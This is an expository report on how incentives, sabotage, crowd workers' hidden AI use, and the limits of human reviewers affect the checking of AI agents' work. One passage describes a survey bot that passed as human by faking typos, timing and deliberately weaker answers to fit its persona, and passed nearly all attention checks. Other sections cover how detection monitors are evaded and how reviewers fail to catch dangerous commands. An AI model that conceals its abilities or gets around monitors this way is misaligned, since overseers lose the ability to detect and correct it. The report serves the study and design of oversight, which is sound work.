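Even a score that rewards honesty can stop doing so when only the winner gets a prize. Suppose ten forecasters answer five unrelated questions, and all believe each event has an 80% chance of happening. If everyone reports 80%, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of winning the prize in a draw.

Now one of them reports 100% on every question. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five events happen, in which case this forecaster gets a perfect score and wins outright. If any event doesn't happen, the others do better. Exaggerating makes the forecasts worse, raising the expected total of squared errors from 0.8 to 1.0, but it more than triples the forecaster's chance of winning.

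In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues offer two ways to award a single prize without this distortion. Both make the prize partly a lottery. If a forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to a score that rewards honesty, the honest forecast also gives the best chance of winning. The drawback is that the most accurate forecaster may lose. The first method gives that person a better chance than anyone else. The second almost certainly picks that person if there are enough questions, but it requires that learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others.

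Most competitions still give the prize to the highest total score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) partly defends this practice by showing that honest reporting is close to the best strategy when there are two forecasters who both think they could win and are unsure enough about the result. This seems less likely to hold in an open contest with hundreds of entrants, where an average forecaster can only hope to finish first by taking risks.

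Copying is another way to score well without contributing anything. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and it gives the bots questions from its public contest before revealing the crowd's forecast. Otherwise a bot could match the people it was supposed to be tested against by repeating a good human forecast, and its score wouldn't measure its own ability.

### When a vote decides who was right

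Prediction markets pay people for being right, so somebody has to decide what happened. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Voters who side with the majority earn tokens and the others lose some, so the vote rewards agreement, much like the ESP Game.

In March 2025, traders on Polymarket had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Token holders voted to settle the market as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Traders accused one large token holder, who reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts, of forcing the result. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own guidance but refused to refund traders.

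Whatever that holder's motive, smaller voters who expected the "yes" side to win had a financial reason to vote with it. People who correctly predicted no deal by the deadline lost their bets, and any tournament that took its answers from this market would have marked their forecasts wrong.

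## Sabotage, bots and workers who pass off AI answers as their own

Foldit's players and Polymarket's voters responded to the rewards their systems offered. Other contributors want a project to fail, and some use an AI model to do the work they are paid for. Both may look like ordinary participants in a project's records.

### The attack on the Shredder Challenge

In 2011 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, offered $50,000 to the first team to piece together five shredded documents and answer questions about them. A team from the University of California, San Diego put the pieces on a shared online board where anyone could move them, and promised contributors a share of any prize. More than 3,600 people volunteered, according to the university. The team started two weeks late but solved three puzzles in four days and rose to second place.

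The crowd fixed most honest mistakes quickly. When someone broke up a correct match on the third puzzle, others restored it within two minutes in 79% of cases and within an hour in 94%.

The attacks began about two days into the fourth puzzle. An attacker scattered the largest group of assembled pieces, and volunteers started putting them back. The attacker then switched to piling pieces on top of one another, so volunteers had to unstack them before matching any. According to CASW Showcase's *How A Lone Hacker Shredded the Myth of Crowdsourcing*, attackers also moved important pieces far off the board, where nobody could see them. The team took the site offline for 12 hours, restored an earlier version and banned the attacker's accounts and internet addresses. Attackers came back under new names, and the team had to reset the board again.

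An anonymous email to the team claimed that the attackers belonged to a rival team and had recruited a crowd on the message board 4chan. Judging by the site's logs, two people appear to have done nearly all the damage, using eight log-ins between them. Recruits who made only a few harmful moves each could also have taken part undetected, because their moves would look like beginners' mistakes.

### Why destroying cost less than building

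The logs show how much work went into building or repairing the puzzle and how much went into destroying it.

| | Building or repairing | Destroying |
|---|---|---|
| First attack | 39,299 moves by 342 users over 38 hours | 416 moves by one user in 55 minutes |
| A smaller, later attack | 628 moves by 16 users in 199 seconds | 190 moves by one user in 133 seconds |

The first attacker undid all of the crowd's work with about 1% as many moves. After the smaller attack, volunteers restored 86 of the 88 broken matches, but spent about eight times as much working time as the attacker. The logs measure only this recovery well, because the team's resets interrupted the larger recoveries.

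The work of repairing sabotage can grow much faster than the attacker's effort. Scattering pieces takes about one move per piece, but putting them back means finding each one's neighbours among all the others. A hundred loose pieces form 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

Backups remove most of this advantage, since one reset restores thousands of matches, but they could not bring participation back to its earlier level. Although 98% of the fourth puzzle's earlier users returned at least once after the attacks, no new users joined, and the crowd took about ten times as long to recover from a setback as it had before. In the remaining two weeks, the crowd finished only about 10% of the puzzle, and the team came sixth. Some of the slowdown may have had other causes, since this puzzle was twice as large as the third and interest might have faded anyway.

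The winning team kept its work private. Its software suggested matching pieces and its members checked them. This took nearly 600 hours, including the programming. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), a game-theory analysis, concludes that open crowdsourcing is better suited to problems where an attack can do little damage. Wikipedia nearly meets this condition because an editor can undo a single bad edit, whereas the UCSD team had to close the whole board.

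### One person with many accounts

Voting offers little protection if one person controls many of the accounts. Suppose a project shows each item to five accounts chosen at random and takes the majority answer. If honest people are right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If one person controls a fifth of the accounts and always votes for the wrong answer, that figure falls to 75%. If that person can also choose which items to vote on, three accounts are enough to decide the answer to any item.

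Adding honest voters helps only if the attacker cannot open accounts just as quickly. On a site that gives each account one vote, the attacker gains a vote with every new account. In Polymarket's disputes, votes depend on how many tokens a person holds, so splitting the tokens among several accounts adds no votes.

Rating contributors may make the problem worse. Accounts controlled by the same attacker always agree, so a method that infers skill from agreement can rank them above honest people. Gold-standard items, whose answers are already known, catch accounts that always give wrong answers, but a patient attacker can answer nearly everything correctly and lie only on the items that matter.

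The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs. It also describes evidence that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the survey payments.

### Early estimates of AI use by crowd workers

Most paid workers don't want to wreck a project, but they can earn more per hour if a model does the writing. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They had trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones, and it was right 99% of the time in tests. Of the 46 summaries they collected, the program flagged 21 as more likely than not to be ChatGPT's and 15 with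 at least 98% confidence, so they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

The team also logged keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The program flagged none of these. Because the sample was small, the estimate has an uncertainty range of about 20% to 61%. It is also a poor guide to other crowd work, because Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT.

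### AI respondents that pass survey checks

By 2025 a program could complete a whole survey without help. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one built around OpenAI's o4-mini model. Westwood gave it a fictional person's age, education, income and home state, along with a memory of its earlier answers. It typed one key at a time, with plausible typos, and took longer to read if its character had less education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are simple questions meant to catch people who aren't reading.

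The program also hid abilities that would have given it away. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when it played someone with a postgraduate degree, but only 30% when it played someone who had not finished high school. It typed 17 every time it answered a question that told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi.

A program that can pass a survey may still be unable to make money on a survey platform. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program would also need an account with a believable history and would have to get past checks on its device and behaviour over many surveys. The reply adds that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else could test his claims. Rothschild and one of his four co-authors have ties to Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research.

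Later studies looked for AI agents among real respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers one that Prolific funded. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers therefore suspect that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test the detector.

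The best evaluation of AI detection so far, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), included a group of people known to be human. The team gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms. People often failed some of the tests, so a high failure rate on those is weak evidence of AI use. The team kept the five that worked best. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, while every commercial agent given simple instructions did. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not statistically different from the in-person rate, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

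### People who consult a chatbot

These tests can miss a person who asks a chatbot for help and then types the answer. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) describe a survey about drones that they ran in the summer of 2025, recording when participants copied and pasted text. They suspected AI use if a participant both copied survey text and pasted outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. On the basic survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

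Suspected AI users also seemed careless. Only 67% answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The leading chatbots could all answer it, so these workers had probably used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions the workers had made since late 2022, across more than 127,000 studies. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but they had used it for only 1% of submissions, and this share did not rise over three years. Twenty-one workers made 64% of the assisted submissions.

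The true rate could be higher, because the histories did not cover the other AI services that three-quarters of the workers also used. It could also be lower, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly, which many Prolific workers do not.

The studies' figures look contradictory partly because they count different things.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
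| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries that looked like ChatGPT's | 33–46% | – |
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected of AI help with a written answer | 83.7% | 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five AI tests | 41% | 6% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | – | 1% |

The choice of platform matters, and the worst figures all come from Mechanical Turk. Copying and pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but some may have been looking up a word or moving their own text.

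### What volunteers say about their own AI use

Zooniverse surveyed its volunteers about AI in 2025. Burgess and Blickhan report that very few respondents said they had used it to complete tasks, and that most thought doing so was never appropriate, or only for very specific tasks. Zooniverse sent the surveys to its entire mailing list to help plan workshops, and did not design them as research. Volunteers who had let AI do their classifications may have been less likely to reply, or to admit it.

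Paid workers seem to underreport their use of AI. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted using it, although a few copied and pasted in ways that suggested they had. Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, about 63% of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those weekly users had behaved like the 408 whose histories the team examined, at least 43% of the whole sample would have used AI on a study. When asked directly, only 11% said they had, and a method that concealed individual answers raised the estimate to 14%. Some people may have forgotten a single use, and the 408 may have been unusually active, but the gap is large.

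There are still good reasons to believe most of the Zooniverse volunteers. They earn nothing by finishing faster, and sending a picture to a chatbot can take longer than classifying it. Volunteers who care about the science might use AI because they think it will improve their answers, so a clear rule may be enough to stop them. In paid research, Sehgal and colleagues found that participants used AI more in longer and better-paid studies. Employees who review AI agents' work are also paid and have long tasks, so the figures from paid research are the better guide to what they might do.

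Using unpaid contributors doesn't protect a project from sabotage. The people who attacked the UCSD board didn't need payment from it. Fortson and colleagues list deliberately corrupted data and AI-generated media among the growing risks to citizen science.

### When a human check is really another AI check

Suppose an AI agent writes 100 reports, ten of which contain an error, and a careful reviewer catches seven of the ten errors, leaving three. If the reviewer instead passes half of the reports to the same model that wrote them, and the model misses nine in ten of its own errors, six errors remain. On average, the reviewer catches 3.5 of the five errors in their half, and the model catches 0.5 of the five in the other half. The log still shows 100 human approvals. Using a different model would help only if it tended to miss different errors.

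Workers' use of AI is hard to detect when they only press an approve-or-reject button, because there is no writing to examine. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, but Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended questions. Researchers also rarely penalised AI use. They approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for unassisted ones. In 60 of the assisted submissions on which researchers had made a payment decision, the instructions had clearly banned AI, and researchers approved all 60.

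### Defences and their costs

Requiring proof of identity makes it harder for one person to run many accounts. In Xu and Malkin's basic survey, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which can be a sign of coordination, while none of the Prolific participants did. Prolific advertises that it checks identity documents, but it differs from Mechanical Turk in other ways too, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. Identity checks also cannot show who wrote an answer, and a verified person can still use a chatbot or sell the account. Asking for a passport would probably drive away many volunteers who only want to spend a few minutes classifying galaxies.

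Some platforms instead test whether a respondent can do something that is hard for AI. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of AI-agent runs. Such tests will probably stop working as models improve.

Logging how people work is the detection method with the best evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test looked for typing that was unnaturally fast or regular, too few keystrokes and suspicious pasting. It flagged every commercial agent that worked alone and none of the people they tested in person. But it caught only 63% of the runs in which a person helped one of the agents, ChatGPT Atlas. An agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. For now, that cost protects surveys that pay little, but not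 work where a reviewer earns much more than $6.23 for each check.

Logging also means monitoring people closely, and it works poorly for tasks that only require clicking. Blocking paste is not an adequate substitute for logging. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were useless, and at least 27% of participants may still have used AI.

Watching reviewers work, either live or on a recording, could catch one who opens a chatbot. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, along with the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams, but they tested neither. Watching every recording at normal speed would take as long as the original work, while watching a random one in 20 would add about 5% to the hours. A reviewer could still consult a phone off screen.

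Relying on known contributors looks promising because a few people account for most AI use. Without the 21 heaviest users, the share of AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. But those users were identified afterwards, and a project would have to identify them in advance. Approval ratings are not enough to identify them. Xu and Malkin accepted only workers rated above 98%, and still suspected more than four in five of those on Mechanical Turk. A useful record would have to combine quality checks from many tasks. Requiring one would make it harder for newcomers to join, and a smaller pool of reviewers may share more blind spots.

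Letting AI take part openly is the easiest defence, and many agents already cooperate. In early 2026 Xu and Malkin asked three commercial agents to fill out their survey. Gemini refused every time, and Claude refused whenever the instructions requested answers without AI. Claude and Perplexity completed 63 surveys and disclosed AI use in 61 of them. Westwood's program, which had instructions to pass as human, shows how easily someone can prevent such cooperation.

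Stall Catchers and Community Notes already give AI its own accounts, which lets a project avoid counting a model's approval of its own work as a second opinion. Fortson and colleagues call for research on records that track both human actions and changes to the AI models involved. A reviewer's record would include which model they consulted and whether they made a decision before consulting it. People will fill it in honestly only if they don't lose their pay for admitting they used AI.

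## How well people catch AI mistakes

Reviewers who do all of the checking themselves still miss errors. Psychologists have measured how many they miss in laboratory search tasks and medical images. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, measured how many software testers missed when asked to approve an AI agent's commands. These studies cover the usual difficulties of checking a machine's work: errors are rare, the reviewer has already seen the machine's answer, and the machine may be better at the task than the reviewer.

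### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 outputs, ten of which contain an error. A checker misses 30% of the errors (the miss rate) and wrongly flags 2% of the good outputs (the false-alarm rate).

- errors caught: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- good outputs flagged: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200
- share of flags that are right: 7/207 ≈ 3%

The checker has cut errors from ten to three, but somebody has to investigate about 30 flags for each real error it catches. Colleagues who see that 97% of the flags are wrong may stop taking them seriously. Overall accuracy is again misleading, because the checker scores about 98% while approving everything without looking would score 99.9%.

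If 1,000 of the outputs contained errors, about 80% of the same checker's flags would be right. So when an AI makes fewer errors, each flag is less likely to be right, even if the checker is as good as before.

A checker can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell bad items from good ones) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before they report something). In the theory's standard model, if this checker became cautious enough to flag only 0.5% of good outputs, they would catch only half of the errors. They would raise about 55 flags, of which five, or 9%, would be correct. A larger share of their flags would be correct than before, but they would miss two more errors.

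### Why people miss rare targets

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, without meaning to. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

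Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the finding in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among toys, fruit and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a target | Targets missed, no corrections | Targets missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
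| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had often noticed the tool just after pressing "no". These searchers took less than three seconds per picture, so this remedy suits fast, repetitive decisions. It would not help someone who had misunderstood a long report, and it requires a delay before an approval takes effect.

Hasty key presses can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when other researchers made people wait before answering. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects, did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Professionals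 showed no reliable advantage over novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, which a pooled analysis of answers would not reveal.

People miss an even larger share of targets when the targets are extremely rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the worked example, errors occur in 0.1% of outputs, and each particular kind of error would be rarer. A checker who found 27% of the ten errors would catch fewer than three. A professional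 might do better, because players of a phone game have little at stake.

### Planting errors to keep checkers alert

If people miss targets because they expect few of them, a project can add more targets. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. In that remedy, people did a burst of searches in which targets were frequent, and learned after each search whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

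In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the test items through the work instead, as projects do with gold-standard items. In one experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer. Students then found more of the real Ts, with no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

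The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When all of the planted targets were Ts, people got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at objects resembling the targets they had seen most often, which may explain why. Planted errors may therefore help reviewers find only the kinds of AI mistake that the designers already know about.

Feedback has opposite effects in these studies. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect worse, probably because hearing "correct, nothing there" many times in a row confirms that targets are rare. Planting targets makes targets seem more common, and Becker and colleagues concluded that it helped more for this reason than because of the feedback.

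Planting errors can add fairly little work. In the worked example, adding 91 errors would raise prevalence from 0.1% to 1%, and adding 1,100 would raise it to 10% for 11% more work. But Becker and colleagues started from 10%, so their results don't show how well planting works when real errors are a hundred times rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. However, a second person doubles the work, and planted errors also show how many errors a reviewer misses.

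### When the machine has already answered

The people in these experiments searched without seeing anyone else's answer. A reviewer of AI output usually does see one, which can lead to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people with this bias may overlook problems the system failed to flag or act on advice that is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

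| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Bias may not explain the whole gap. Correct suggestions probably helped with difficult images, and the radiologists might have scored below 80% on their own. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a good product's would be, so the radiologists had more reason to be suspicious than someone reviewing an AI that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

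Other evidence about experts is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had Mechanical Turk workers judging matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The participants in all four studies that found no bias were specialists doing their own kind of work, but this was also true of the radiologists.

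*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy case, cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and trust in AI. The difference may come from the cadets' training or from how the academy selects them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A review form that requires one click to approve a suggestion but a written explanation to reject it will therefore probably let more errors through.

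### Approval rates for coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software on a user's computer, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

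That figure alone is very weak evidence of how much attention people pay. The checker in the worked example caught 70% of errors and still approved 97.9% of outputs, because nearly all of them were fine. A person who rejected 3% of requests at random would have almost the same approval rate but catch only 3% of the errors. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they did not approve everything by reflex. But people may reject a plan that contains no mistakes because they want something different.

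To measure how carefully people review requests, researchers have to include some that should be rejected. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and the testers weren't told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier that screens each command blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

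The testers added very little to the classifier. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers had rejected only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

One reason to expect real users to do better is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was dropping most permission requests, a change that makes its product more convenient. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment, so it does not show how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. Still, real users' miss rate would have to be far below 86% for permission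 requests to be a dependable check.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the approval requests altogether or told the software not to ask again about commands. In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewing only those changes might work better than approving every command, since the requests would be fewer and more obviously important, but the experiment did not test this.

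### Whether a person improves on the AI

A reviewer can catch some errors and still make the final results worse by overruling correct answers. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the net effect in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which yielded 370 comparisons in all. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

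Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss came from tasks where people chose between set options, where the average effect was −0.27. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, averaged +0.19. That gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, because only 34 comparisons involved creation, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

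Relative skill mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate AI shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
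| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in most oversight nodes.

The AI in these experiments is now old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the later studies in the analysis, from 2022 and 2023, already showed no overall gain or loss. The team that ran the analysis has since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates it. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35).

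The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because the others did not include a test of the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments. The AI agents that extracted the numbers may have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Combinations of people and AI came closer to outperforming both people alone and AI alone, or did outperform them, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. The newer result is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier finding about skill, because dividing the work lets each side do what it is better at, whereas having a person approve everything at the end does not.

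### Judges who hear both sides

Some researchers hope that people can check an AI that knows more than they do by following a debate between two AIs. Carro and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 507 non-experts, using questions from ten areas of science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic and chose between a true and a false statement about one detail. They then read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. A comparison group instead questioned a single AI adviser that had been told to argue for one of the statements, true or not.

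| What judges heard | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Most of the corrections came from people who had started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Accuracy among people who had started with a true belief rose from 62% to 70%.

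The single adviser raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. A reviewer who reads only an agent's own case for its work is in much the same position. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate. Of the people who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. A project could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to check again.

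The benefit of debate is less certain than the table suggests. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be a return towards 50%. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which chance could produce with so few judges. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

In a mixed version, 105 people each read a debate and then discussed it with two language models that argued for opposite statements. The people's accuracy went from 50% to 54% after reading the debate and to 57% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant.

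AI judges were more accurate than people before debate because they had already learned many of the answers, but debate did not reliably improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Among models told to start from a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. These models may have just been following that instruction, so the results are weak evidence that people are more willing than AI to change their minds.

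### Rules that require a human check

Many laws and policies nevertheless rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. He also argued that requiring it can do harm, because it reassures the public about systems that would otherwise look too flawed to use, and shifts blame from the agencies and companies responsible for a system to the employee who approved its output. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

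One could reply that a weak check is better than none. People working with AI do better on average than people alone, so a rule that keeps a person involved may still lead to better decisions than people made without AI. A reviewer who can reverse decisions also gives anyone wronged by one a person to appeal to, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't measure. Poor results in experiments may also be a reason to train reviewers and redesign their work before giving up on human review.

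Which side is right depends largely on whether the promise of a human check leads an agency to deploy a system it would otherwise reject. Suppose an agency will accept at most five errors in 10,000 decisions, and its system makes ten. If the agency assumes that a reviewer will catch 70% of them, it expects three to remain and deploys the system. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as the software testers did, between eight and nine remain. The reviewer still prevents an error or two, but without the rule the agency would not have used the system. If the agency would have used it anyway, the same reviewer is a small improvement. The agency could estimate the actual catch rate by planting known errors in a trial run, which would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for.

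## When human attention limits the whole system

Even a reviewer who caught every error could check only a limited number of outputs an hour. If AI agents send work faster than reviewers can check it, the work either waits or goes through unchecked. Designers therefore need to know how quickly reviewers work and whether enough of them will stay.

### How a queue builds up

Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 outputs an hour and 2% of them need a human check, so 20 an hour arrive for review. The reviewers can clear 22 an hour. They have enough time for all the work, but a queue still forms whenever several difficult outputs arrive close together. In the simplest model, the average time from an output's arrival to the end of its review is:

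1/(capacity − arrivals)

If reviewers can check 22 outputs an hour and 20 arrive, the average time from an output's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(22 − 20), or half an hour, although the review itself takes less than three minutes on average. If arrivals rise to 21.5 an hour, the average time rises to two hours. At 22 an hour, the queue grows without limit. These figures are based on the assumptions that outputs arrive at random, that most reviews are short but a few are long, and that the reviewers act as one team handling one output at a time.

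When reviewers are near their limit, a small increase in work can greatly lengthen the delay. With 20 arrivals an hour, the reviewers are busy 91% of the time. If the share of outputs needing a check rises from 2% to 2.15%, arrivals reach 21.5 an hour, which fills three-quarters of the reviewers' spare time and quadruples the delay. The same would happen if a manager saw the spare time as waste and filled three-quarters of it with more work.

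Spare time also determines how quickly reviewers can recover from an interruption. If they stop for eight hours while the agents keep working, 160 outputs pile up. If the reviewers can check only two more outputs an hour than the agents produce, they need another 80 hours to catch up.

There are several ways to shorten the queue. The table starts from 21.5 arrivals an hour and an average time of two hours.

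| Change | New average time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send 1.8% of outputs for review instead of 2.15% | 15 minutes | Nobody checks the outputs that are no longer sent |
| Review each output faster, raising capacity by 10% | 22 minutes | Reviewers may miss more errors |
| Add reviewers, raising capacity by 10% | 22 minutes | Qualified people may be expensive or hard to find |
| Check a random half of the outputs sent for review | 5 minutes | Errors in the other half get through |
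| Produce 900 outputs an hour instead of 1,000 | 23 minutes | Less work gets done |

Sampling shortens the queue most in this example. It is enough to estimate how often the agents make mistakes, as the Euclid team did with the images its networks had rejected, but it doesn't help if every mistake could do serious harm.

### eBird's filters and reviewers

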